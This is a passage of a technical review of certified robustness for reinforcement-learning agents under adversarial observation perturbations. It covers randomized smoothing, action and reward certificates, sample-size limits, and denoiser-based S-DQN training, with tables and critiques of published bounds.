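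The radius also varies within a game, which an average does not show. In Wu and colleagues' Pong trace, the radius stays low while the ball moves towards the opponent, rises steeply as the ball returns to the agent's paddle, and drops sharply once the opponent has missed. The actions that are easiest to change are therefore the ones that matter least, which is some reassurance for the defender.

### How the number of samples caps the radius

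With 100 samples, the sampling margin alone sets the largest possible values in the table, however stable the agent is. If all 100 votes go to one action, the corrected shares are 1 − 0.122 = 0.878 for that action and 0.122 for the runner-up. Since Φ⁻¹(0.878) is 1.163 and Φ⁻¹(0.122) is −1.163, the radius is 1.163σ, or 0.116 at σ = 0.1 and 0.058 at σ = 0.05. The same cap applies to averages, because rescaled Q-values, like vote shares, can't exceed 1.

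Sun and colleagues mention that more samples would enlarge the radius, but they don't calculate the cap. Their best agent reaches 97% of the cap in Freeway and 99% in RoadRunner, so those two results reflect the sample count more than the agent and can't show how much more robust it is than they indicate. The S-DQN built on a plain DQN reaches 53% of the cap in Pong, so its radius there does reflect disagreement among the votes.

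The cap is low compared with the size of attacks in this field. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by one grey level was enough to make an ordinary DQN lose every point in Pong. That change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.33, almost three times the best radius in the table.

Much of the shortfall comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity and is wasteful when every sample is a yes-or-no vote. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution instead. For 100 unanimous votes, it finds the share p at which p¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.970 instead of 0.878. The runner-up can then have at most 0.030. These are the resulting caps at σ = 0.1 and 95% confidence:

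| Noisy copies | Cap with Hoeffding | Cap with exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.177 | 0.275 |
| 10,000 | 0.225 | 0.343 |

Certifying against the one-grey-level attack would take about 6,000 unanimous votes with the exact method and about 6 million with Hoeffding's inequality. Sun and colleagues call 10,000 copies impractical, and Wu and colleagues needed 2 to 9 seconds to process that many for a single step. This is too slow to certify every decision during play, but a researcher who only wants to report the radius can compute it offline.

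No valid method can improve on the exact binomial cap when the votes are unanimous. An action with a true share just above 0.970 wins all 100 votes more than 5% of the time, so a method that gave a higher share for that result would be wrong too often.

There is more room for improvement when the votes are split. The usual approach computes separate bounds for the leader and the runner-up, and divides the permitted error between them. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) instead bounds the difference between the top two classes directly from their joint distribution. On the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 77.4% to 78.0%, and at radius 2.5 from 58.2% to 61.4%.

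Liang also reports an increase from 0% to 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5. This looks too large, because the standard method's radius is largest when the vote is unanimous, and in that case a joint bound should enlarge it by less than a fifth with 100 samples or more. The preprint has a single author and several broken references to its own equations, so the smaller gains also need independent confirmation. Its experiments cover only image classifiers.

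The empirical Bernstein inequality, another tool that Liang applies, could improve mean smoothing. Its margin depends mostly on how much the samples vary and less on their possible range. In the example with a range of [−10, 10], suppose the Q-values have a standard deviation of 1 across the noisy copies. With 100 copies, the margin falls from 2.45 to 1.66 and the radius rises from 0.007 to 0.017. With 10,000 copies, the margin falls by a larger proportion, from 0.24 to 0.04.

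### Intervals for continuous actions

The action bound for a PPO agent limits each component of the action separately. Deriving it from averages would again require a known range for the outputs. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, faced the same problem with object detectors, networks that return the coordinates of a box around each object in an image. They solved it by taking the median over the noisy copies. If the network's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, the bound on the mean is useless because the outputs have no upper or lower limit, but a perturbation of size ε can move the median by at most ε/σ.

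The derivation bounds a percentile of the actions by counting how many fall at or below a threshold. Let p be the percentile of interest, which is 0.5 for the median, and define a lower percentile p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). Let y be the value at percentile p₋ of the actions on the unattacked noisy copies. For each copy, record 1 if its action is at most y and 0 otherwise. These values lie between 0 and 1, so the Lipschitz result applies to their average, which is p₋. After a perturbation of size ε, the average can be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₋) + ε/σ) = p. At most a fraction p of the attacked actions can therefore lie at or below y, so their p-th percentile can't be below y. The same argument, applied to actions above a threshold, gives an upper limit at percentile p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

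With σ = 0.2, the noise level that Sun and colleagues use for PPO, and ε = 0.1, the median action under attack stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the unattacked actions. At ε = 0.3, the interval runs from the 7th to the 93rd percentile. These intervals cover a narrow range of actions only if the policy chooses similar actions for most of the noisy copies. Sampling 100 copies and applying Hoeffding's margin widens the interval for ε = 0.1, which then runs from the 21st to the 79th percentile.

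The number of samples also limits this guarantee. Chiang and colleagues use the exact binomial distribution to decide which of the sorted samples can serve as a bound. With 100 samples and 95% confidence, the smallest sample is a valid lower bound only down to about the 3rd percentile. The samples therefore give no interval for attack budgets above 1.89σ, or 0.38 when σ is 0.2.

To compare agents, Sun and colleagues define the Action Divergence. They take the vector from the lower to the upper limits of all the action components, compute its ℓ2 length, and divide by 2ε. The result is roughly how far the action could move per unit of perturbation, so lower is better. They average it over 50 episodes and over budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, having found that the ratio hardly depends on the budget. Part of each value is sampling error. If the noisy actions are normally distributed, the sampling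 margin accounts for 38% of the interval's length at ε = 0.1 and 17% at ε = 0.3.

| Base algorithm | Walker, +RS | Walker, S-PPO | Hopper, +RS | Hopper, S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.030 | 2.926 | 4.187 | 1.618 |
| SGLD-PPO | 2.221 | 1.401 | 1.375 | 0.656 |
| WocaR | 2.431 | 1.125 | 1.466 | 0.778 |
| RADIAL | 7.964 | 8.665 | 2.766 | 2.305 |
| ATLA | 6.062 | 4.218 | 16.994 | 8.964 |

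Training with the noise lowers the divergence for every algorithm here except RADIAL in Walker, where it rises by 9%. The choice of base algorithm matters at least as much. SGLD-PPO and WocaR, which penalise or anticipate bad perturbations during training, have lower divergence when smoothed only at test time than plain PPO has when trained with the noise.

When the divergence is highest, the guarantee excludes almost none of the actions the agent could take. In Hopper, each of the three torques ranges from −1 to 1, so the diagonal of the full action range is 3.46. ATLA with test-time-only smoothing has a divergence of 16.994, which implies an average interval diagonal of about 3.4 at ε = 0.1. For S-PPO built on SGLD-PPO, the average diagonal is 0.13.

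## Guaranteeing the reward of a whole episode

One changed action can invalidate every later certificate, so Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. Many such changes don't lower the reward, as when the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, so a guarantee on the total reward can hold even if some actions change.

### How an adaptive attacker breaks the classifier proof

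The classifier proof does not directly give a radius for a whole episode when the adversary is adaptive. Applying it would mean treating the observations from all steps as one input, the Gaussian noise at every step as one large noise vector, and "the agent scores at least 15" as the class. The proof compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the clean input and one on the perturbed input, but an adaptive adversary can change the shape of the second distribution.

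Kumar and colleagues show this with a two-step episode. The agent acts on a noisy first observation, and the attacker can learn something about the noise from that action. Suppose the attacker then shifts the second observation up when the first noise was positive and down when it was negative. Over many episodes, the pairs of noisy observations form a Gaussian split into two halves, which are shifted in opposite directions. No single shift of the original Gaussian produces this distribution, so the overlap argument from the classifier proof doesn't apply.

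Their own proof models the episode as an exchange. At each step, the environment and the agent produce a state, an observation and the previous action. The attacker sees all of this, along with the noise from earlier steps, and chooses a perturbation before fresh noise is added to the observation. At the end, a function h maps the complete record to yes or no, for example according to whether the total reward passed a threshold. If the result is yes with probability p without an attack, the proof has to find how far an attacker with episode budget B can lower that probability. It doesn't assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, so it also covers agents that see only part of the state.

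### Reducing every attack to one push

The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Among all outcomes that have probability p without an attack, the lemma identifies the one that a given attack makes least likely. It consists of the records for which the ratio of attacked to unattacked probability density is below some cutoff. For a fixed shift of a Gaussian, these records lie on one side of a flat boundary, as in the classifier proof. For an adaptive attack, the set can be very complicated, so Kumar and colleagues simplify the attack until the calculation becomes easy.

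They first remove the attacker's own randomness. An attacker who picks perturbations at random does no more damage on average than the most damaging of those choices would, so some deterministic attacker is at least as strong. They then lengthen the final perturbation until the attack uses exactly the budget B, which cannot weaken the worst-case attack.

The next step merges perturbations, working backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything before the last two perturbations is fixed, the length of the first and the budget left for the second are known. Over these two steps, the noise distributions with and without the attack are Gaussians whose centres are a known distance apart, and the worst-case probability depends only on that distance. A single perturbation of the same total length, placed at the earlier step and pointing along the first coordinate, therefore gives the same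 probability. Repeating the merge leaves an attacker who uses all of B on the first coordinate of the first observation, which is the result of their adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma.

A shorter argument shows why the merging works. The logarithm of the density ratio depends on the attack only through the sum of the products ε_i·η_i, where ε_i is the perturbation at step i and η_i is the total offset that the agent receives. The attacker must choose each ε_i before the noise of that step is drawn. If it spends its whole budget, so that the squared norms of the perturbations add up to B², the sum of products in unattacked play is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σB. The attacker can use earlier results to choose directions and divide the budget, but this doesn't change the distribution.

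The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows σ and the agent's weights, but only if the attacker can't predict the noise. An attacker who can reproduce the random number generator's output could cancel the noise.

For the simplified attacker, the calculation is the same as for a two-class classifier. If X is the record of an unattacked episode and Y the record under any attack with budget B, then

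P[h(Y) = 1] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), whenever P[h(X) = 1] ≥ p.

An agent that wins 99% of its unattacked games is thus guaranteed to win at least 91% when B equals σ, 63% when B is 2σ and 43% when B is 2.5σ. Only the ratio B/σ matters, so doubling the noise level doubles the budget the agent can withstand, provided it still wins as often with the extra noise.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, using a one-step game. The agent takes the good action if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a cutoff, and the bad action otherwise. An attacker who adds B to that coordinate lowers the chance of success to exactly the bound. A better guarantee for a particular game therefore requires knowing more about the game or the agent than the value of p.

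### From a probability to a mean reward

The theorem bounds the probability of reaching one reward threshold, so bounding the mean reward requires applying it at every threshold. For a score that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, the mean is P(score ≥ 1) + P(score ≥ 2) + …, and applying the theorem to each term gives a lower bound on the mean under attack. Kumar and colleagues write the general case as an integral over the distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the reward is at most x.

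They estimate F by playing the game with noise and no attacker. With m episodes and confidence 1 − α, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees that the true F is within √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) of the measured one at every x at once. They play 10,000 episodes in each environment, so the margin at 95% confidence is 1.4 percentage points.

That margin is large for an agent that almost never fails. Even with a perfect record, the guaranteed success rate is only 98.6% without an attack, and it falls to one half at B = 2.2σ. The exact binomial method is much better at this extreme. For a single yes-or-no outcome, its guaranteed rate doesn't fall to one half until B = 3.4σ. The method also helps in Cartpole, where the agent earns one point for each of 200 steps that the pole stays up. Each step's survival probability is estimated separately with 99.975% confidence, so that all 200 estimates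 hold together with 95% confidence. With a perfect record, half the reward would still be guaranteed at about B = 3.1σ. The resulting certificates were slightly better than those from DKW.

The other tasks are one-point Pong, the shortened Freeway on its hard setting, and Mountain Car. The Mountain Car task omits the usual fuel penalty, so the reward is 1 if the car reaches the top within 999 steps. A certificate that requires the action to stay the same can't handle Mountain Car's continuous acceleration, but a certificate on the reward works without modification. In both Cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed mean reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. This comparison favours the undefended agent, because a stronger attack could lower its score further, while no attack within the budget can push the smoothed agent below its bound.

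Two details of the set-up affect how to read these certificates. The agents choose each action based on several recent frames, and the attacker may perturb a frame only when it first appears. The altered frame stays in the agent's memory without using more of the attack budget. The Atari games also repeat some of the agent's actions at random. Without that randomness, as Kumar and colleagues point out, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, and attacks on its observations would have no effect.

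### Why long games defeat the certificate

In a full game of Pong, the certificate of Kumar and colleagues no longer beats the undefended agent, because the theorem allows for one early perturbation ruining all the later points, even though the points are only loosely linked. Suppose a budget of 2.2σ could halve the agent's chance of winning a single point. To do the same to each of 21 points, the attacker would need a total budget of √21 × 2.2σ, or about 10σ. The certificate doesn't account for this and may already fall to half at 2.2σ. It stays roughly the same in the longer game, while an undefended agent keeps more of its reward because the attacker has to spread the same budget over more points.

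If the budget is stated per step, the certificate weakens as the game gets longer. Since B = ε√H, a game four times as long halves the certified per-step budget. Some of this loss is avoidable, because perturbations after step t can't affect rewards already earned by then. Certifying the reward at step t separately, as in Cartpole, requires a budget of only ε√t. But most of the loss remains, because the theorem still assumes that every earlier perturbation can affect the reward at step t.

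### Three bounds from CROP

Wu and colleagues set a per-step budget ε and give three kinds of reward certificate. Two of them treat the entire episode as a function of its noise, which the authors call global smoothing. The first bounds the mean reward by limiting how fast it can change as the perturbations grow. If the total reward lies between Jmin and Jmax, the mean can fall by at most

(Jmax − Jmin) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ.

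The formula is loose because it uses only the mean and the range. The constant √(2/π) is about 0.8, so the bound gives no useful guarantee once B = ε√H exceeds 1.25σ, even for an agent with a perfect score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a bound on a chosen percentile of the reward as a tighter and more practical alternative.

CROP's bound on the mean reward also holds against attackers who adapt, although Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that CROP handles only those who do not. Their objection fairly describes the proof for global smoothing, which treats the perturbations as a fixed vector. But by the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, no attack, adaptive or not, lowers the probability of any outcome by more than 0.4 × B/σ, because the cumulative normal curve is never steeper than 0.4. Summing this limit over all reward thresholds shows that an adaptive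 attacker can lower the mean by at most half as much as the CROP formula allows.

The third certificate, local smoothing, returns to single actions. The smoothed Q-values at each state are used to find which actions a perturbation within the budget could cause. A search follows all of these actions and takes the lowest total reward of any branch. This total is an absolute lower bound on the episode's reward, rather than a bound on its average or a percentile. The bound also holds against adaptive attackers, because the certificate for an action covers every perturbation within the radius, whatever the attacker knew when choosing it.

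The search can require a lot of computation. If the attacker can force either of two actions at 30 different steps, the search may have to follow about a billion branches, so this certificate suits short episodes and agents whose actions are mostly certified. The search also has to replay the game from the states it visits, which is easy in a deterministic simulator and much harder elsewhere.

### ReCePS: a convex problem in place of the worst case

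Mu and colleagues also certify the mean reward but describe the attacker differently. They treat an attack as changing the probability distribution over whole episodes from p to q, and measure the change with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Even an adaptive attacker with budget B can raise the KL divergence by at most B²/(2σ²), because each perturbation adds at most its squared length divided by 2σ². Every permitted attack therefore produces a distribution within that divergence of p, so the lowest mean reward over all such distributions is a valid guarantee.

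Searching over all such distributions directly is impossible, but the dual problem has only two unknowns, ν and η. The guarantee is the largest value of

ν [ η − E f*(η + ε_D − J/ν) ], with ν > 0.

Here J is the reward of an unattacked episode, ε_D is the limit on the divergence, and f* is the convex conjugate of the function f that defines the divergence. The method uses a small number of episodes to choose ν and η, then a larger number to estimate the expectation with a confidence margin. Every pair of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice only loosens the guarantee.

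The approach extends to attackers that Gaussian smoothing in ℓ2 does not cover. Mu and colleagues certify reward against changes to the observation whose absolute values have a limited sum (the ℓ1 norm), and against an attacker who alters a limited number of the agent's actions. They describe the certificate for altered actions as the first of its kind.

They also report tighter guarantees than earlier methods for ℓ2 perturbations. They attribute the gain to working with the mean directly, because they think Kumar and colleagues lose information by dividing the reward into thresholds. That explanation can't be right with unlimited episodes. If the reward in the one-step game that makes the earlier theorem tight falls steadily as the first coordinate rises, a single push attains the bound at every threshold at once. The mean computed from all thresholds is therefore the best possible guarantee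 from the distribution of unattacked rewards. A divergence set contains other distributions as well as every real attack, so its lowest mean can't be higher.

If an agent wins 99% of unattacked games and B equals σ, the KL version guarantees a win rate of 78% under attack, while the theorem guarantees 91%. Other divergences may give guarantees closer to the theorem's. Any improvement that Mu and colleagues measured must come from how the methods handle a limited number of episodes, or from a comparison that used few thresholds.

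### The percentile bound for S-DQN and S-PPO

Sun and colleagues certify a percentile of the episode reward. The derivation is the same as for action bounds, with the total reward in place of the action. Under any attack with budget B, the p-th percentile of the reward is at least the q-th percentile of the unattacked reward, where q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). For example, when B = σ, the median reward under attack is at least about the 16th percentile of the unattacked reward.

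Computing the bound involves no attack. The 1,000 episodes per agent use one noisy copy of each observation, so the certified agent differs from the tested one, which combines several. These are the published bounds for Pong and Freeway at the smallest and largest per-step budgets:

| Agent | Pong, ε = 0.001 | Pong, ε = 0.005 | Freeway, ε = 0.001 | Freeway, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN on a RADIAL agent | 20 | 18 | 31 | 28 |
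| S-DQN on a plain DQN | 18 | 14 | 31 | 28 |
| S-DQN trained under attack | 18 | 11 | 31 | 27 |
| Plain DQN+RS | −21 | −21 | 13 | 9 |
| RADIAL+RS, SA-DQN+RS and WocaR+RS | −21 | −21 | 20 | 19 |

The "+RS" agents have no guarantee in Pong, but they lose nearly every point there even without an attacker, so we can't learn anything further about the certificate from this result.

The budgets are very small. If pixel values are whole grey levels, a per-step budget of 0.005 lets the attacker change only one pixel by one level in each frame. The guarantee is more useful when stated for the whole episode, because it then covers an attacker who uses the entire budget of 0.25 on a single frame, which is enough to change about 4,000 of the 7,056 pixels by one level.

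A guaranteed median also doesn't limit how low the scores below it can be. With a guaranteed median of 18, an attacker could still make the agent lose almost half its games by 21 points, for a mean score of about −1.5. A guaranteed mean of 18 would rule that out.

For the simulated bodies, episodes last 1,000 steps and σ is 0.2.

| Base algorithm | Walker, +RS | Walker, S-PPO | Hopper, +RS | Hopper, S-PPO |
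|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1,263 → 657 | 4,585 → 2,189 | 1,300 → 895 | 1,959 → 1,206 |
| SGLD-PPO | 4,159 → 1,839 | 4,496 → 4,420 | 1,773 → 1,212 | 2,783 → 2,661 |
| WocaR | 4,235 → 2,178 | 4,345 → 4,296 | 2,076 → 1,473 | 1,691 → 1,360 |
| RADIAL | 1,160 → 420 | 1,648 → 550 | 2,073 → 1,146 | 2,865 → 1,574 |

Each cell gives the bound at ε = 0.002 and then at 0.01. Sun and colleagues write that S-PPO agents have higher bounds than their counterparts that are smoothed only at test time. This is true throughout the table except for WocaR in Hopper.

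Each bound is a percentile of an agent's unattacked scores, so it also shows how reliably the agent plays without an attack. In Walker, the bound for plain S-PPO drops from 4,368 at ε = 0.008 to 2,189 at ε = 0.01. If the bound is for the median, these budgets correspond to about the 9th and 5th percentiles, so the robot probably falls early in somewhere between 5% and 9% of its unattacked episodes. S-PPO built on SGLD-PPO has no such drop, so its failures, if any, are rarer. At larger budgets, this kind of certificate depends almost entirely on an agent's worst few episodes, so preventing occasional failures raises it more than improving typical play does.

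### Whether the percentile bound covers adaptive attackers

Sun and colleagues' proof does not cover an adaptive adversary because it treats the perturbations of the whole episode as one fixed vector, added to noise that is independent of it. This assumption fails when the attacker reacts to earlier noise. They cite Kumar and colleagues' finding that classifier guarantees do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, yet their own proof follows Chiang and colleagues' proof for object detectors, which have no later steps for an attacker to adapt to.

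The theorem of Kumar and colleagues repairs the proof without changing the formula or the budget. Let r be the q-th percentile of the unattacked reward, and let h be 1 when the episode reward is at least r. Without an attack, h is 1 with probability at least 1 − q. Under an adaptive attack, the probability is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − q) − B/σ). Because Φ⁻¹(1 − q) = −Φ⁻¹(q) = B/σ − Φ⁻¹(p), this equals Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)), or 1 − p. The reward under attack therefore falls below r in at most a fraction p of episodes, which is the original claim.

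### What 1,000 episodes can support

The repaired formula requires the true q-th percentile, and 1,000 episodes aren't always enough to estimate it. A per-step budget of 0.005 gives B/σ = 2.5 in Pong and Freeway, and 5 in RoadRunner, where σ is half as large. The check below, which is not in the paper by Sun and colleagues, gives the percentile that a median bound needs in RoadRunner and the number of episodes expected to fall below it.

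| Per-step budget ε | B/σ | Percentile needed | Episodes expected below it, of 1,000 | Published bound, S-DQN on RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 15.9 | 159 | 36,200 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 2.3 | 23 | 29,400 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 21,612 |
| 0.004 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 14,163 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 14,001 |

At the largest budget, the guarantee depends on bad games as rare as about 3 in 10 million. The agent may never have such games, but 1,000 episodes are too few to rule them out.

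Sun and colleagues do not say which percentile they certify, but it can be inferred from the RoadRunner figures. Suppose it is the median, their formula for q applies, and their code interpolates between neighbouring scores. At the three largest budgets, the bound then lies between the lowest and second-lowest of the 1,000 scores. If those two scores were 14,000 and 21,800, interpolation gives 21,612, 14,163 and 14,001, exactly as published. Scores in multiples of 100 also reproduce the published figures for the other five RoadRunner agents with a bound above zero. The bound of 14,001 is thus the worst score in 1,000 unattacked games, plus one point from interpolation.

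Even if none of 1,000 games falls below some score, the true rate of such games could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The sample therefore supports a median bound only up to B = 2.75σ, which in RoadRunner is a per-step budget of 0.00275. The published values are for budgets of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, which exceed this limit. At 0.005, the 1,000 games show only that at least 1.2% of attacked games would still reach the lowest score observed.

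The published bounds apply their margin for sampling error to the wrong quantity. For 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, which Sun and colleagues subtract from p before applying the formula, lowering p from 50% to 46.1%. The margin should be subtracted from q, the much lower percentile that has to be estimated from the unattacked episodes. That would leave nothing to certify once B exceeded 1.77σ, or 2.75σ with the exact binomial method.

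The largest budget in Pong is just inside that limit. A median bound at 2.5σ requires the 0.62nd percentile, and about six of the 1,000 games should score below it. For 95% confidence, the bound has to be the second-lowest score. The published figures correspond to the fifth-lowest, which gives about 74% confidence. The bounds of 11 to 18 may therefore be slightly too high, but because Pong scores are whole numbers, the correction could be one point or zero.

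The S-PPO bounds are more reliable. At their largest budget, B/σ is 1.58 and the required percentile is 5.7, so about 57 episodes should fall below that percentile, and the misplaced margin makes little difference.

Confirming the RoadRunner bound at 0.005 would take about 10 million games with no score below it. That is about three and a half years of continuous play at 0.0042 seconds per step, the speed that Sun and colleagues measured in Pong with one noisy copy. Doubling σ to 0.1 would lower B/σ to 2.5, for which 1,000 episodes could be enough, but their S-DQN built on a plain DQN scores 39,200 in RoadRunner at that noise level, compared with 47,480 at σ = 0.05.

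## Training a smoothed Q-learning agent with a denoiser

S-DQN gets its high clean reward from a denoiser, which removes the noise from each frame before passing it to an ordinary pretrained Q-network, which stays unchanged. Sun and colleagues took this design from image classification, where smoothing had run into the same problem four years earlier.

### Denoised smoothing for image classifiers

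*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to certify image classifiers without retraining them, including commercial ones that outsiders can only query with images. Smoothing works poorly on ordinary classifiers because they misclassify noisy images. With a standard ImageNet classifier, smoothing alone certified only 4% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and adding a denoiser in front of the classifier raised this to 33%. A classifier trained on noisy images, as in Cohen and colleagues, reached 52%, so the denoiser recovered a little over half of the difference.

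A poor denoiser shrinks the certified radius but can't invalidate the certificate. Earlier defences tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks later broke them. The denoiser here has an easier task because it only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, whose distribution the defender knows.

Salman and colleagues compared two losses for training the denoiser. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the denoised image and the clean one. The stability loss penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the denoised image differently from the clean image. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artefacts in the images but gave better certificates. On CIFAR-10, the stability loss worked best on its own. On ImageNet, training with it from scratch took too much compute, so they trained with the reconstruction loss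 first and then switched to the stability loss.

### The training loop

S-DQN replaces the classifier with a trained Q-network. The denoiser is a DnCNN, a convolutional network designed to estimate the noise in an image and subtract it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the current frame s, pass the result through the denoiser D and the Q-network, and take the action with the highest Q-value. With some probability, take a random action instead, as in ordinary DQN training.
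2. Store the clean frame, the action, the reward and the clean next frame.
3. Draw a batch of stored transitions and add fresh noise to the frames.
4. Compute two losses and adjust the denoiser's weights to reduce their weighted sum.

Playing on noisy frames during training takes the agent to the states it will meet afterwards, including those that follow a mistake. Storing the clean frames gives the denoiser a target and allows each frame to be reused many times with different noise. The method therefore needs clean observations during training, which a simulator provides but a robot whose camera is always noisy might not.

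When training ends, the agent switches from one noisy copy per step to a vote over several (hard smoothing).

### What the two losses contribute

The total loss is λ₁L_R + λ₂L_TD, where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. With δ for the noise and N for the number of pixels, the reconstruction loss is

L_R = (1/N) ‖D(s + δ) − s‖².

The temporal-difference loss starts from the error

η = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(D(s + δ), a),

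and equals η²/2 when |η| is below 1 and |η| − 1/2 otherwise, which limits the influence of very large errors.

The reconstruction loss gives the denoiser a correction at every pixel and keeps its output close to the kind of frame the Q-network already handles. But it weights all pixels equally. Suppose the ball in Pong covers four pixels that differ from the background by half the brightness range. A denoiser that erases the ball adds only 0.00014 to the loss, while one that leaves all the noise in place at σ = 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Erasing the ball therefore adds little to this loss, even though the agent can't play without seeing it. The temporal-difference loss penalizes that error heavily because the Q-values depend on where the ball is.

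This second loss serves the same purpose as the stability loss but has a different target. The closest equivalent of the stability loss would train the denoiser to reproduce the Q-values that the network gives the clean frame. A well-trained Q-network roughly satisfies the Bellman equation, so the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is close to Q(s, a) on average, and both versions push the denoiser in the same direction. The temporal-difference target is noisier because it depends on the outcome of a single transition, and it covers only the action taken. Matching all the clean Q-values directly would probably give a steadier signal. However, the temporal-difference target includes the actual reward, so the denoiser can correct some of the Q-network's errors. This correction is limited to one step of lookahead, because the Q-values in the target stay fixed.

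Sun and colleagues don't report the weights λ₁ and λ₂, or any result with only one of the losses removed. Their ablation removes the whole denoiser, so it can't separate the effects of the individual losses.

Training took 300,000 frames and roughly 12 hours, compared with 17 hours for RADIAL and 40 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. The 12 hours appear to cover only the denoiser, so an S-DQN built on a RADIAL agent would take about 29 hours in all.

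### Scores with a plain or robust base agent

Sun and colleagues built three main versions. The first puts the denoiser in front of a plain DQN, and the second in front of a RADIAL agent. The third also uses a plain DQN, but trains the denoiser under a gradient attack that accounts for the smoothing noise. In the table, the columns with a single budget show scores under that same gradient attack, and the last column shows scores under a learned attacker. The scores for the unsmoothed RADIAL agent are under the ordinary forms of both attacks.

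| Game and agent | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.05, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, S-DQN on plain DQN | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| Pong, S-DQN on RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| Pong, S-DQN trained under attack | 20.6 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| Pong, RADIAL unsmoothed | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, S-DQN on plain DQN | 34.0 | 33.0 | 28.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
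| Freeway, S-DQN on RADIAL | 33.0 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Freeway, S-DQN trained under attack | 32.6 | 32.6 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 30.4 |
| Freeway, RADIAL unsmoothed | 32.6 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| RoadRunner, S-DQN on plain DQN | 47,480 | 23,320 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, S-DQN on RADIAL | 39,380 | 39,360 | 25,640 | 13,020 | 11,220 |
| RoadRunner, S-DQN trained under attack | 42,780 | 42,620 | 27,380 | 2,840 | 0 |
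| RoadRunner, RADIAL unsmoothed | 39,620 | 43,520 | 15,500 | 620 | 3,560 |

The plain version has the best clean score in two of the three games, and in Pong it also performs well under attack. In RoadRunner it loses half its score at the smallest attack budget, drops to 3,460 at 0.02 and scores zero from 0.03 upwards. The unsmoothed RADIAL agent scores higher there at every budget until both are close to zero.

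Training under attack helps in Freeway and RoadRunner but hurts in Pong. Under the same attack used in training, the Pong agent scores 1.6, while the version trained without the attack scores 18.4. Each score is an average of only five episodes, but the episodes vary too little to explain the difference. An unlucky training run might explain it. Sun and colleagues trained each PPO agent 15 times because results varied so much between runs, but they don't mention repeating the training for DQN.

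They also tried SA-DQN and WocaR as base agents, and in RoadRunner the best agent under strong attack comes from this additional test:

| Base agent in RoadRunner | Base alone, clean | S-DQN, clean | S-DQN, ε = 0.03 | S-DQN, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 48,320 | 47,480 | 0 | 0 |
| RADIAL | 39,620 | 39,380 | 25,640 | 13,020 |
| SA-DQN | 46,680 | 44,560 | 36,600 | 27,160 |
| WocaR | 32,480 | 39,120 | 7,520 | 2,100 |

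S-DQN built on SA-DQN scores 27,160 at a budget of 0.05. At that budget, SA-DQN without smoothing scores 100 and S-DQN on a plain network scores 0. The combination probably does better because the noise and the denoiser weaken the perturbation without removing it. Even a remnant of one grey level can defeat a plain DQN, but SA-DQN is trained to withstand changes of about that size. Measuring how far an attack moves the denoiser's output would test this explanation.

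SA-DQN is not the best base in every game. At 0.05, the agent built on it scores 13.4 in Pong and 26.8 in Freeway, while the one built on RADIAL scores 20.8 and 32.0. Clean scores are easier to predict. In RoadRunner, the finished agent's clean score is within 5% of its base agent's for every base except WocaR, so when a base agent has given up clean reward for robustness, the finished agent's clean reward is lower too.

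### Choosing the noise level

Sun and colleagues trained the plain version at four noise levels:

| Game | σ | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 21.0 | 8.0 | −20.8 | −20.8 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 18.6 | −20.6 |
| Pong | 0.1 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.2 | 18.4 |
| Pong | 0.15 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 34.0 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
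| Freeway | 0.05 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Freeway | 0.1 | 34.0 | 33.0 | 28.0 | 6.6 |
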